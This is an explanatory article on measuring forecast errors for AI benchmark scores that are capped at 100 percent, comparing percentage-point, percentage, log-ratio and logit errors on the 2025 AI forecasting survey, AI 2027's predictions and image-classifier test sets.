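# Measuring forecast error on benchmark scores that cannot exceed 100 percent

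## Bounded scores and the ways to measure a forecast's error

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. The tasks may be multiple-choice questions, competition mathematics problems or bugs in real software. Kearns (2026) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that benchmarks are the standard way to find out what a language model can do. An evaluator runs the model on all n tasks, counts the k tasks it solves, and publishes the share p = k/n, usually as a percentage.

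People who want to know where AI is heading forecast percentage scores on benchmarks, such as the best model's score on a particular test at the end of next year. When the date arrives, they compare the forecast with the outcome to measure the error. This is harder than it looks because the score cannot leave a fixed range. A company's revenue can exceed a forecast by any amount, but a score can exceed a forecast of 97 percent by at most three points. A two-point miss is therefore small in the middle of the range but possibly large near the end, and the usual formulas give different values for how large.

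### Floors, ceilings and saturation

The lowest score of interest often lies above zero. A model that guesses at random among four answer options gets about 25 percent right, and 25 percent is then the floor. The ceiling can lie below 100 percent, since some questions have wrong answer keys or no solution at all. Anyone who knows both limits can put the score back on a scale from 0 to 1:

rescaled score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

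With a floor of 25 percent and a ceiling of 100, a score of 40 percent becomes 0.20. In the formulas below, p is a share between 0 and 1, rescaled this way where a benchmark needs it.

As models improve, their scores crowd together under the ceiling. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when two things hold: the differences between the top models are too small to tell from noise, and their scores are close to the ceiling. If only the first holds, they speak of stagnation, which a new generation of models may end. To judge the differences they compare the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the sampling noise in the scores. For a score p on n tasks the usual estimate of that noise, the standard error, is

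standard error ≈ √( p(1 − p) / n )

They replace n with its square root so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the comparison. They found saturation in nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks, and more often in the older ones.

Several frontier models now score above 90 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no MMLU score. The same paper warns that a developer may also drop a benchmark to save money or to look better. In either case, the score needed to check a forecast may never be published.

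### Sigmoids and backtests

A straight line through scores of 70, 80 and 90 percent reaches 110 percent two steps later. Forecasters therefore often fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that leaves the floor slowly, climbs fastest in the middle and flattens under the ceiling. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses the logistic version, in which a single input x, some measure of a model's capability, determines the score:

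p = σ(bx + c), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here b sets the curve's steepness and c sets its position. The fit uses only frontier models, which are those that score at least as high as every model with a smaller x. For a benchmark with limits other than 0 and 1, the curve becomes floor + (ceiling − floor) · σ(bx + c), and the forecaster may also have to estimate the floor, the ceiling, or both.

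The function that undoes σ is the logit, or log-odds:

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds, the number of tasks solved for each task failed. At 50 percent the odds are 1 and the logit is 0. At 90 percent the odds are 9 and the logit is 2.2, and at 99 percent the odds are 99 and the logit is 4.6. Scores below 50 percent have negative logits, and the logit has no upper or lower limit. Taking the logit of both sides of the sigmoid gives a straight line, logit(p) = bx + c, so a forecaster who assumes logistic progress can fit a line to the logits and convert the result back into percentages.

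Forecasters use backtests to check whether such a curve predicts anything, because waiting for new scores is slow. They pick a past date, fit the method only to data from before that date, forecast the scores that came afterwards, and compare the forecasts with the actual scores. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) distinguishes a fixed origin, with a single cut-off date, from a rolling origin, where the cut-off moves forward step by step and each step yields a new test. A rolling test can keep all the older data as it advances, and the paper recommends this for short series, which benchmark histories nearly always are.

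A backtest is useful only if the fit uses no information from after the cut-off. Hewamalage and colleagues call the use of such information leakage, and give the example of smoothing or normalising a whole series before splitting it. With benchmarks, a more tempting form of leakage is to set the sigmoid's ceiling at 93 percent because one already knows that the scores levelled off there. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* uses backtests for their normal purpose, which is to choose a forecasting method. It compares methods on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, and applies the one that did best to three agent benchmarks whose future scores nobody yet knew.

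### Four ways to state one error

Let f be the forecast and a the actual score, both as shares between 0 and 1. A negative error then means that the forecast was too low. (Many forecasting texts, Hewamalage and colleagues' among them, subtract the other way round.)

- Percentage-point error = 100 · (f − a)
- Percentage error = 100 · (f − a) / a
- Log accuracy ratio = ln( f / a )
- Logit error = logit(f) − logit(a)

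The percentage-point error is the difference between the forecast and the actual value. Dividing it by the actual value gives the percentage error, which, according to Hewamalage and colleagues, forecasters devised for high-volume inventory series, where it can naturally be read as a percentage loss. This measure treats high and low forecasts unequally, because a forecast of a positive quantity can be at most 100 percent too low but any percentage too high. Choosing the method with the smallest average percentage error therefore tends to favor methods that forecast too low. Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection and model estimation*, proposes correcting this with the log accuracy ratio, which gives a forecast of double the outcome and a forecast of half the outcome errors of the same size with opposite signs. For small errors, the percentage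 error is about 100 times the log accuracy ratio.

The logit error is also the logarithm of a ratio, in this case the forecast odds divided by the actual odds. An error of −1.1 means that the forecast odds were about a third of the actual odds, because e^(−1.1) is about 0.33.

All four formulas also work on the failure rate, 1 − p, which is the share of tasks the model did not solve, with 1 − f replacing f and 1 − a replacing a. To summarise many forecasts, one takes the mean or median of the errors without their signs, called the mean or median absolute error.

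### A two-point miss at three levels

Suppose a forecast is two points too low on each of three benchmarks. Models solve about half the tasks on the first, most on the second, and nearly all on the third.

| Measure | 50 against an actual 52 | 90 against 92 | 97 against 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point error | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Percentage error, score | −3.8% | −2.2% | −2.0% |
| Percentage error, failure rate | +4.2% | +25% | +200% |
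| Log accuracy ratio, score | −0.039 | −0.022 | −0.020 |
| Log accuracy ratio, failure rate | +0.041 | +0.223 | +1.099 |
| Logit error, score | −0.08 | −0.25 | −1.12 |
| Logit error, failure rate | +0.08 | +0.25 | +1.12 |

The forecast in the last column has the smallest percentage error of the three when the error is computed on the score, but by far the largest when it is computed on the failure rate, because the forecaster expected three failures in a hundred and there was one. For the same forecasts and outcomes, the mean absolute percentage error over the three benchmarks is 2.7 percent if one counts successes and 76 percent if one counts failures. A measure of forecasting quality should not depend on whether a leaderboard reports accuracy or error rate, which is a matter of custom.

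The log accuracy ratio has the same defect, and it can reverse the ranking of two forecasts of a single outcome depending on whether it is computed on successes or failures. If the actual score is 90 percent and the forecasts are 85 and 94 percent, the second forecast has the smaller error on successes (0.043 against 0.057, ignoring signs). The first has the smaller error on failures, because its 15 percent failure rate is too high by a factor of 1.5, while the second's 6 percent is too low by a factor of 1.67.

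Logit error is the same size whether the benchmark score counts successes or failures. Switching from one to the other inverts the odds, so logit(1 − p) = −logit(p), and the error changes only its sign. Percentage-point error has this symmetry too, but it gives a point the same weight at every score, whereas logit error gives a point more weight the closer the score is to 0 or 100 percent.

### How the measures fit together

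Writing out the logarithms shows where the logit error gets its values:

logit error = ln( f / a ) − ln( (1 − f) / (1 − a) )

It is the log accuracy ratio of the scores minus the log accuracy ratio of the failure rates. In the table's last column, this is −0.020 − 1.099 = −1.12.

When both scores are close to 0, both failure rates are close to 1, so their ratio is close to 1 and the second term is close to 0. The logit error then approaches the log accuracy ratio of the scores. For example, a forecast of 1 percent against an actual 3 percent has a logit error of −1.12 and a log accuracy ratio of −1.10. When both scores are close to 1, the first term is close to 0 instead, and the logit error approaches the log ratio of the failure rates with its sign reversed. In effect, the logit error measures relative error in whichever is rarer, successes or failures, and shifts smoothly from one to the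 other as scores rise.

Its link to percentage points comes from the slope of the logit. Since logit(p) = ln(p) − ln(1 − p), the slope is 1/p + 1/(1 − p), which equals 1 / (p(1 − p)). A small step in p therefore changes the logit by that step divided by p(1 − p). Turned round, with the point error written as a share:

f − a ≈ logit error × p(1 − p)

The multiplier is 0.25 at a score of 50 percent, 0.09 at 90 percent and about 0.01 at 99 percent. The approximation is good when the error is small compared with the distance to the nearer limit. With p set to the actual score, it gives the correct 2.0 points in the table's first column, 1.8 in the second and only 1.1 in the third. The third result is so low because the slope of the logit changes almost threefold between 97 and 99 percent. Setting p to the midpoint, 98 percent, gives 2.2.

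The formula implies that the same error in logits becomes a smaller error in points as the score approaches 100 percent. If a method's forecasts are always half a logit too low, the exact miss is 12.2 points when the actual score is 50 percent, 5.5 points at 90 percent and 0.6 points at 99 percent. As scores rise each year, the method's error in points shrinks even though the method has not improved, so saturation can hide a failed forecast.

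### Why ratios lose their meaning near a cap

Percentage errors and log ratios suit quantities that can grow without limit, such as revenues, populations and sales. They depend on conditions that scores on a nearly solved benchmark do not meet.

One condition for using the percentage error is that the data have a meaningful zero. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, restrict the measure to such data, and they studied economic and demographic series, which typically meet the condition. A benchmark score has two possible zeros, no tasks solved and no tasks failed, and the table shows how much the percentage error changes depending on whether one divides by the share solved or the share failed. If guessing earns 25 percent, the effective floor is 25 percent rather than zero.

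A large error must also be possible. When the actual score is 97 percent, the highest possible forecast is 100, so a forecast that is too high cannot have a percentage error above 3.1 percent, however poor the reasoning behind it. For quantities without a cap, percentage error is limited only for forecasts that are too low, but near a ceiling it is also limited, much more tightly, for forecasts that are too high.

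The last condition concerns noise. Tofallis recommends relative accuracy particularly for data whose scatter grows with their size, such as sales, which vary by more dollars at large firms than at small ones. The scatter of a benchmark score shrinks as the score rises above 50 percent. A benchmark of 500 tasks has sampling noise, calculated from the standard error formula, of about 2.2 points at a score of 50 percent, 1.3 at 90 percent and 0.4 at 99 percent. Dividing the error by the score gives a miss of the same size less weight near the top, even though noise accounts for less of it there.

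The logit has problems too, because a single task can change it a lot when scores are near 100 percent. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, solving one more task raises the logit by 0.04 at a score of 52 percent and by 0.70 at 98 percent. A large logit error near the top can therefore come from just two tasks, possibly badly written ones, and at exactly 0 or 100 percent the logit is infinite. A large logit error means that the odds of solving these particular tasks were far from the forecast, but it doesn't prove that the forecaster badly misjudged the models' ability.

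Logits are also hard to picture, so researchers commonly work in logits and report errors in percentage points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) did this in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, where they predicted missing entries in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Their median absolute error on hidden scores was 4.6 points. In a stricter test, they predicted the scores of 27 newly released models, using data from before each model's release and five of its known scores, and the median error was 4.83 points. Such figures are easy to understand, but they pool benchmarks at every score level, and a 4.8-point error is respectable for a score of 50 percent but poor for one of 95 percent.

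### Skill against a no-change forecast

None of the four measures tells a reader whether the forecast was worth making. For that one needs a rival, and the simplest is the no-change forecast, which takes the last observed score as the prediction for the next. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that for a pure random walk, a series that moves up or down by chance from wherever it stands, no method can beat it except by luck. The comparison yields a single number:

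skill = 1 − (error of the method) / (error of the no-change forecast)

Both errors are absolute values, or averages of them. A skill of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means the method did no better than a no-change forecast, and a negative value means it did worse. If the last score was 96 percent, the forecast 97 and the outcome 99, the method missed by 2 points and the no-change forecast by 3, so the skill is 0.33. In logits the misses are 1.12 and 1.42 and the skill is 0.21, so dividing by another forecast's error does not remove the need to choose a scale.

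Dividing by the no-change forecast's error corrects for the shrinking room for error as scores approach 100 percent. If models start at 50 percent and gain one logit a year, their scores will be 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98 percent. The no-change forecast misses by 23 points in the first year, then by 15, 7 and 3. A method's errors must shrink at the same rate for its skill to stay constant.

Skill cannot be calculated when the best score does not change, because the no-change error is then zero. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) shows that ordinary series with repeated values produce infinite or undefined results for this reason, and scores on saturated benchmarks often repeat. One remedy is to average the errors over many forecasts before dividing. Hyndman and Koehler prefer to divide by the average no-change error within the period used for fitting, which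 is seldom zero. When scores follow a sigmoid, this second remedy makes late forecasts look better than they should. In the example just given, someone who fitted a method to the first two years would divide by 19 points, the average of 23 and 15. In the fourth year, even the no-change forecast, which misses by 3 points, would get a scaled error of 0.15, although 1 is supposed to mean no better than no change.

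## The 2025 AI forecasting survey: the same forecasts under different measures

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which the website AI Digest collected predictions of how far AI would advance during 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 participants, who could skip any question. Five questions were about the best score an AI system would reach on a particular benchmark by 31 December 2025. The rest were about OpenAI's risk ratings for its models, the revenues of AI companies and public concern about technology.

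Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. About three-quarters said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The forecasts therefore come from people who expected fast progress, not from a cross-section of experts. Between 345 and 380 respondents answered each benchmark question.

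Four of the five benchmarks measure the percentage of tasks solved. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects, and Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. OSWorld has about 360 everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath has several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

The group's forecast for each is the median of the respondents' median predictions, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. A median depends only on the order of the answers, and converting percentages to logits preserves that order, so the logit of the median forecast is also the median of the logits. Calculating the average of the logits would require every individual answer.

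### Five measures of the same four misses

In the table, the log failure-rate ratio is the log accuracy ratio computed on failures, so its sign is the reverse of the others.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome | Points | Percentage error | Log accuracy ratio | Log failure-rate ratio | Logit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 | +8.8% | +0.084 | −0.465 | +0.55 |
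| Cybench | 62% | 82% | −20.0 | −24.4% | −0.280 | +0.747 | −1.03 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 | −17.4% | −0.191 | +0.378 | −0.57 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 | −1.7% | −0.017 | +0.012 | −0.03 |

The SWE-bench row works out as follows:

- Percentage points: 88 − 80.9 = 7.1
- Percentage error: 7.1 / 80.9 = 8.8%
- Log accuracy ratio: ln(0.88 / 0.809) = 0.084
- Log failure-rate ratio: ln(0.12 / 0.191) = −0.465
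- Logit error: ln(0.88 / 0.12) − ln(0.809 / 0.191) = 1.99 − 1.44 = 0.55

The last figure also equals 0.084 minus −0.465, by the identity in the previous section. Most of the logit error comes from the failures. The forecasters expected 12 out of every 100 problems to go unsolved, and 19 did.

Every measure ranks the FrontierMath forecast as the most accurate and the Cybench forecast as the least accurate, but the order of OSWorld and SWE-bench depends on the measure. In percentage points, the OSWorld miss is nearly twice the SWE-bench miss, and OSWorld is also the worse forecast by percentage error and log accuracy ratio. SWE-bench is worse by log failure-rate ratio. In logits the two errors are almost equal, at 0.57 for OSWorld and 0.55 for SWE-bench. For SWE-bench, the forecast odds of solving a task were 1.73 times the actual odds, while for OSWorld the actual odds were 1.77 times the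 forecast odds.

The two errors are nearly equal in logits because each percentage point changes the logit more as scores approach 100 percent. Each point changes it by about 0.045 between 60 and 72.6 percent, and by about 0.077 between 80.9 and 88 percent. If faulty problems put the true ceiling of SWE-bench Verified below 100 percent, the SWE-bench error is larger.

### How close is "fairly close"?

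Epoch AI called the median forecasts basically right for FrontierMath and "fairly close" for OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified, and singled out Cybench as the exception. But at the time it gave the OSWorld outcome as 66.3 percent, which it later corrected to 72.6 percent.

Under the old outcome, the OSWorld forecast was 6.3 points too low, a miss similar in size to the SWE-bench forecast's 7.1 points too high. In logits, the OSWorld error was 0.27, half the SWE-bench error of 0.55. The correction doubled the OSWorld error on both scales, so the two forecasts are now about equally good in logits but no longer in points. Someone who judges by points should now either stop calling the OSWorld forecast "fairly close" or stretch the phrase to cover a miss of 12.6 points. Someone who judges by logits can keep the same verdict for both forecasts, though whether a factor of 1.75 in the odds counts as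 "close" is subjective.

The choice of measure matters even more for two forecasts from a different crowd. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* put the same questions on a public forecasting site, where the predictions as of November 2025 were 90.2 percent for SWE-bench Verified and 59.8 percent for FrontierMath. The first was 9.3 points too high and the second 19.1, but their logit errors were nearly equal, at 0.78 and 0.77. The Metaculus crowd came much closer than the original survey on OSWorld, predicting 72 percent, and on Cybench, predicting 73.9 percent. Its mean absolute error over the four benchmarks was 9.3 points, compared with 10.1 for the original survey, or 0.51 logits compared with 0.54. This is a small improvement given ten more months of information, perhaps because many users had not updated their answers.

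Survey respondents could add an 80 percent interval, a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the outcome. An outcome inside the range in percentages is also inside it in logits, so the share of intervals that contain the outcome is the same on either scale. Epoch AI found that 87.0 percent of the 146 valid intervals for SWE-bench Verified contained the outcome, as did 85.8 percent of the 127 for OSWorld. The shares were lower for FrontierMath (76.5 percent) and Cybench (70.0 percent). SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld are close together on this measure, as they are in logits. This is weak support for the logit view because the shares depend on how wide people made their intervals as well as on where they centred them. Epoch AI may also have counted the OSWorld intervals before it corrected the outcome.

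### What the four outcomes rest on

The errors in the table look precise, but the scores behind them are less solid than one decimal place suggests.

The OSWorld outcome is the hardest to interpret. Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, notes that the benchmark's maintainers update it continuously, that a major update in July 2025 changed most tasks, and that about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. Traders discussed the same problem under Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, a play-money prediction market on the survey question. One of them compared scores on the original test with scores on its revised version, OSWorld-Verified. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 26–28 percent to about 36, while an OpenAI agent fell from 36 percent to about 31. Lifland, who settled the survey's questions, at first wanted the outcome to reflect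 a best estimate for the original version, but a trader later reported that the revised version counted. Some of the 12.6 points may therefore come from the change of test rather than from unexpectedly fast progress, and no choice of scale can separate the two.

Cybench has a different weakness, its small size. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting who came third in the survey, explains on her blog Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic ran only 39 of the 40 tasks and that its model Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them, which gives the score of 82 percent. With the missing task, the score would have been either 80 percent, for a logit error of −0.90, or 82.5 percent, for a logit error of −1.06. The sampling noise of a score of 82 percent on 39 tasks is about 6 points, against 1.8 for the SWE-bench outcome. The miss of 20 points is still more than three times the noise, so the conclusion that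 forecasters underestimated the Cybench score stands. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and found two likely causes: people had not extrapolated the existing trend, and many thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores on a hacking test.

The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly by luck, because it combined earlier forecasts that tended to be too low with later ones that tended to be too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24 percent, when the previous best had been 2 percent. Epoch AI puts the median forecast of people who answered before the announcement "around 30%" below the outcome, and that of people who answered after it around 10% above. The outcome itself is fairly secure, since Manifold (2025) also lists 40.7 percent as the top score on the benchmark's three original tiers of difficulty on 21 December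 2025.

Those figures only make sense as percentage points. A median 30 percent below the outcome in relative terms would be 28.5, but Binksmith and colleagues report that o3's 24 percent had already exceeded the earlier group's median. The two medians were therefore probably near 11 and 51 percent, with logit errors of about −1.7 and +0.4. The pooled median was 40 percent. On any scale, a pooled median can have a small error even when the groups' medians have large errors in opposite directions. Such a split would also help explain why fewer intervals contained the FrontierMath outcome than the SWE-bench one.

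### Skill depends on where the forecast starts

A no-change forecast would have had a large error on OSWorld, where the best score almost tripled, and a much smaller one on SWE-bench Verified. Calculating the forecasters' skill, however, requires specifying the last observed score.

Epoch AI's table gives starting scores for SWE-bench Verified of 55.0 percent, and 71.7 percent after the announcement of o3. If the starting score is 55.0 percent, the no-change forecast misses by 25.9 points and the skill is 1 − 7.1/25.9 = 0.73. If it is 71.7 percent, the no-change forecast misses by 9.2 points and the skill drops to 0.23. Binksmith and colleagues mention a third possible starting score, 62 percent, which the best system had reached by the end of December 2024.

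| Benchmark | Starting score | Skill in points | Skill in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 62% | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 0.23 | −0.07 |
| Cybench | 35% | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Cybench | 45% | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Measured against a no-change forecast of 71.7 percent, the survey's SWE-bench forecast has positive skill in points and slightly negative skill in logits. The survey's forecast of 88 percent was 7.1 points above the outcome of 80.9 percent, and the no-change forecast was 9.2 points below it. The logit stretches the scale more above 80.9 percent than below, so the survey's error is the larger of the two in logits (0.55 against 0.51).

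There are good reasons not to use 71.7 percent as the baseline. Binksmith and colleagues excluded it because, by their account, OpenAI had given o3 five attempts at each problem and kept the best, while the survey's rules allowed only one. A baseline obtained under looser rules than the outcome makes the no-change forecast look better than it was. A no-change forecast should also use only information that respondents had, and the AI Futures Project's count of ranked participants shows that 138 answered before o3 and 275 after. Epoch AI adds that some respondents reasoned from 55 percent because the organisers updated the reference scores only several weeks into the survey. Ideally, each respondent's baseline would be the one from the day they answered. With only the pooled median available, 62 percent is the most defensible starting score, which gives a skill of 0.62 in points or 0.42 in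 logits.

The starting scores for Cybench and FrontierMath are also open to doubt. The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35 percent, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45 percent for OpenAI's o1. For FrontierMath, the starting score of 24 percent for o3 came from OpenAI's own test, while the final score of 40.7 percent came from Epoch AI's, which gave o3 only 18.7 percent. These choices matter less because the scores rose so much afterwards. When the starting score is close to the outcome, as it usually is on a nearly solved benchmark, the denominator is small and a disagreement of a few points changes the skill more.

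### RE-Bench, a score that can exceed 1

The fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. It consists of seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, such as making code run faster or lowering a model's error. On each problem, the working starter code provided scores 0 and a human engineer's strong reference solution scores 1. The benchmark score is the average over the problems. An AI system that beats the reference solution scores above 1, so the score is not a percentage of problems solved.

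The median forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1 and the outcome was 1.13, a relative error of −2.7 percent. Percentage error suits RE-Bench better than the other four benchmarks, since zero means no improvement over the starter code and there is no complementary score that counts failures. RE-Bench still has an upper limit, because there are limits to how fast code can run and how low a model's error can fall. Epoch AI averaged METR's estimated maxima for the seven problems and got 1.82. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that 1.5 to 1.8 seemed attainable with a week of work, and about 2.0 with unlimited time.

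Some respondents forecast more than 1.82. Epoch AI suspects that they had not thought about a limit at all, which is plausible because the scale does not end at the familiar 100 percent. Such forecasts are difficult to convert to logits when the ceiling is only an estimate. A forecast of 1.9 has a finite logit if the ceiling is 2.0, but none if it is 1.82. The exact ceiling hardly matters for the median forecast, which has a logit error of −0.07 with limits of 0 and 1.82, and −0.06 with a ceiling of 2.0. The outcome is also uncertain, because it comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks that newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher.

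### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

Like the survey's respondents, the AI Futures Project overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over the next few years, in which the best score reaches 85 percent by the middle of 2025. According to its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the starting score was 72 percent and the best actual score was 74.5 percent, from Claude Opus 4.1. The forecast was 10.5 points too high, a percentage error of 14.1 percent and a logit error of 0.66. At the end of the year, the best score was still about four points below 85.

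The scenario's authors did not grade themselves with any of these measures. They estimated a pace of progress, where 1 means that things moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. For a single score that starts at s, the simplest version is

pace = (a − s) / (f − s)

that is, the gain that happened divided by the gain predicted. For SWE-bench Verified this is 2.5/13, or 0.19. In logits it is 0.16.

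Pace and skill are closely related. When a score rises, but by less than predicted, the forecast's error is the predicted gain minus the actual gain. Dividing by the actual gain, which is the error of the no-change forecast, gives 1/pace − 1, and so

skill = 2 − 1 / pace

A pace of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a skill of exactly 0, which means the forecast was no more accurate over that period than predicting no change. At any slower pace, a no-change forecast would have been closer. At a pace of 0.19, the skill is −3.2, because the scenario missed by 10.5 points and a no-change forecast would have missed by 2.5.

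Pace, like skill, depends on the starting score. In the discussion of *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, Aaron Staley complained that the scenario had never defined the best score at the time of writing, and pointed out that the benchmark's public leaderboard then showed only 62.4 to 65 percent. With a starting score in that range, the pace is about 0.5 and the skill is close to zero. The scenario's forecast is still poor, but changing the denominator alone means it is no longer far worse than a no-change forecast.

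The authors measured pace because they wanted to revise a timetable. They could use a pace multiplier to estimate, at least roughly, how much later the scenario's events should come, which they could not do with a miss of 10.5 points. Across all their quantitative predictions, they found progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, averaging over categories such as revenue and computing power. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, but seven of them concern computing power, and the authors did not want that subject to count for so much.

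Their grade for how much AI speeds up AI research is also sensitive to the starting point. The blog Second Thoughts puts it at 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted. In replies to readers, the AI Futures Project conceded that this was arguably too harsh. When they wrote the scenario, they had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025, and the actual speed-up only reached roughly that level by late 2025. There had been a good deal of progress from the lower actual start, but a grade measured from the overestimate largely left it out.

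### When to prefer points and when logits

Percentage points are easy to understand, and they are the right measure when the consequences of an error are proportional to the difference in score. Suppose a company plans to have an AI system attempt a thousand tasks like those in a benchmark and to pay people a fixed sum to redo each failure. If it forecasts 88 percent and the actual score is 80.9, it will have 71 more failures than it budgeted for. If it forecasts 60 percent and the actual score is 72.6, it will have 126 fewer. The second forecast misallocates more money, but measuring the errors in logits would hide this from the company, because the two misses are about equal on that scale.

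Sometimes a particular score matters in itself. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that computer science students had solved 72.4 percent of the original OSWorld tasks. A forecast of 60 percent meant that AI systems would still be clearly behind the students at the end of 2025. The outcome was 72.6 percent, which is level with the students if we ignore the changes to the test. For someone who cares about that threshold, the useful facts are the forecast, the outcome and the students' score, all in percent.

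Logits are useful for comparing forecasters across benchmarks, because errors in percentage points shrink near the ceiling. If scores follow equally steep logistic curves, forecasters with equal logit errors have misjudged progress by the same amount. The SWE-bench forecasters expected saturation, and Epoch AI reports that some explicitly cited how quickly benchmarks saturate once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve. They misjudged the curve by as much as the OSWorld forecasters did, which is hard to see when errors are measured in points.

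Measuring errors in logits assumes that benchmark scores follow logistic curves with a ceiling of 100 percent. Nobody has shown that this holds for these four benchmarks, and where it does not, equal logit errors need not mean equal misjudgements. For a single benchmark, it seems best to report the error in percentage points first. Logits are fairer for comparing or averaging several benchmarks at different levels, but the percentage-point errors should be reported alongside them so that readers can see what happened.

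### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project opened a second survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January that year. It covers benchmark scores, revenues, the speed-up of AI research and public opinion. In one question, which Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* reproduces, respondents predict how many months METR's time horizon will take to double. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete half the time. The organisers will fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon for models that set records in the preceding twelve months, then divide ln 2 by its slope. A doubling time has no ceiling like 100 percent, so an ordinary ratio of forecast to outcome works well, although METR can run out of tasks long enough to measure the horizon.

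No interim grading of the 2026 survey is known as of early October 2026, though the organisers had issued one for the first survey by May 2025. An early hint is a forecast Cotra made on her blog in January 2026. She expected the longest reported time horizon to rise from 4 hours and 49 minutes to 24 hours by the end of the year. That summer, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that this had already seemed clearly too low by early March.

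## Image classifiers and scaling laws: choosing the scale on which to measure error

The OSWorld and SWE-bench forecasts each missed by a little over half a logit. That makes them equally good only if an error of that size is as serious at 65 percent as at 85 percent. The logit scale is convenient because it has no upper or lower limit and treats successes and failures alike, but other transformations share these properties and can lead to a different judgment of the same forecast. Research on image classifiers, and on how models improve with computing power, gives some evidence for choosing between them.

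### The same models on two test sets

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs that serve as standard tests for image classifiers. To check the results, researchers built a second test set for each, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Models scored lower on the new photographs, but a model's accuracy on the old set predicted its accuracy on the new one.

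Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, needed that prediction as a baseline. They took the published accuracies of many trained models, added several simple classifiers that do badly on CIFAR-10, and fitted a straight line from old accuracy to new. They did this with raw accuracies, logits and probits. The probit of p is Φ⁻¹(p), the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. It is 0 at 50 percent, 1.28 at 90 percent and 2.33 at 99 percent.

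| Scale | R-squared, CIFAR-10 | R-squared, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| Probit | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Logit | 0.998 | 0.996 |

R-squared is the share of the variance that the line explains. Switching to the logit scale reduces the unexplained share from 1.9 to 0.2 percent for CIFAR-10 and from 1.6 to 0.4 percent for ImageNet.

The fitted line for CIFAR-10 is

logit(new accuracy) = 0.832 · logit(old accuracy) − 0.474

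A model with 50 percent on the old photographs should therefore get 38.4 percent on the new ones, a model with 90 percent should get 79.5, and a model with 99 percent should get 96.6. One more point on the old set corresponds to about 0.8 points on the new set near an old score of 50 percent, and to about 2.8 near 99 percent. In logits, an increase of 1 on the old set corresponds to an increase of 0.83 on the new set at every score. This straight-line relationship supports using the logit scale, because a unit for comparing models, or for comparing a forecast with an outcome, is more useful if its value does not depend on the starting point.

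Each R-squared is relative to the scatter on its own scale. Stretching the ends of the scale spreads out the best and worst models, which can raise R-squared without improving the predictions. A fairer test would convert all the predictions back to percentage points and compare the errors there. The line also relates scores on one test to scores on a near copy of it, so it can't be used to judge whether scores rise by a steady number of logits per year. The results are good evidence against raw percentages but only weak evidence for the logit in particular, because the probit does almost as well.

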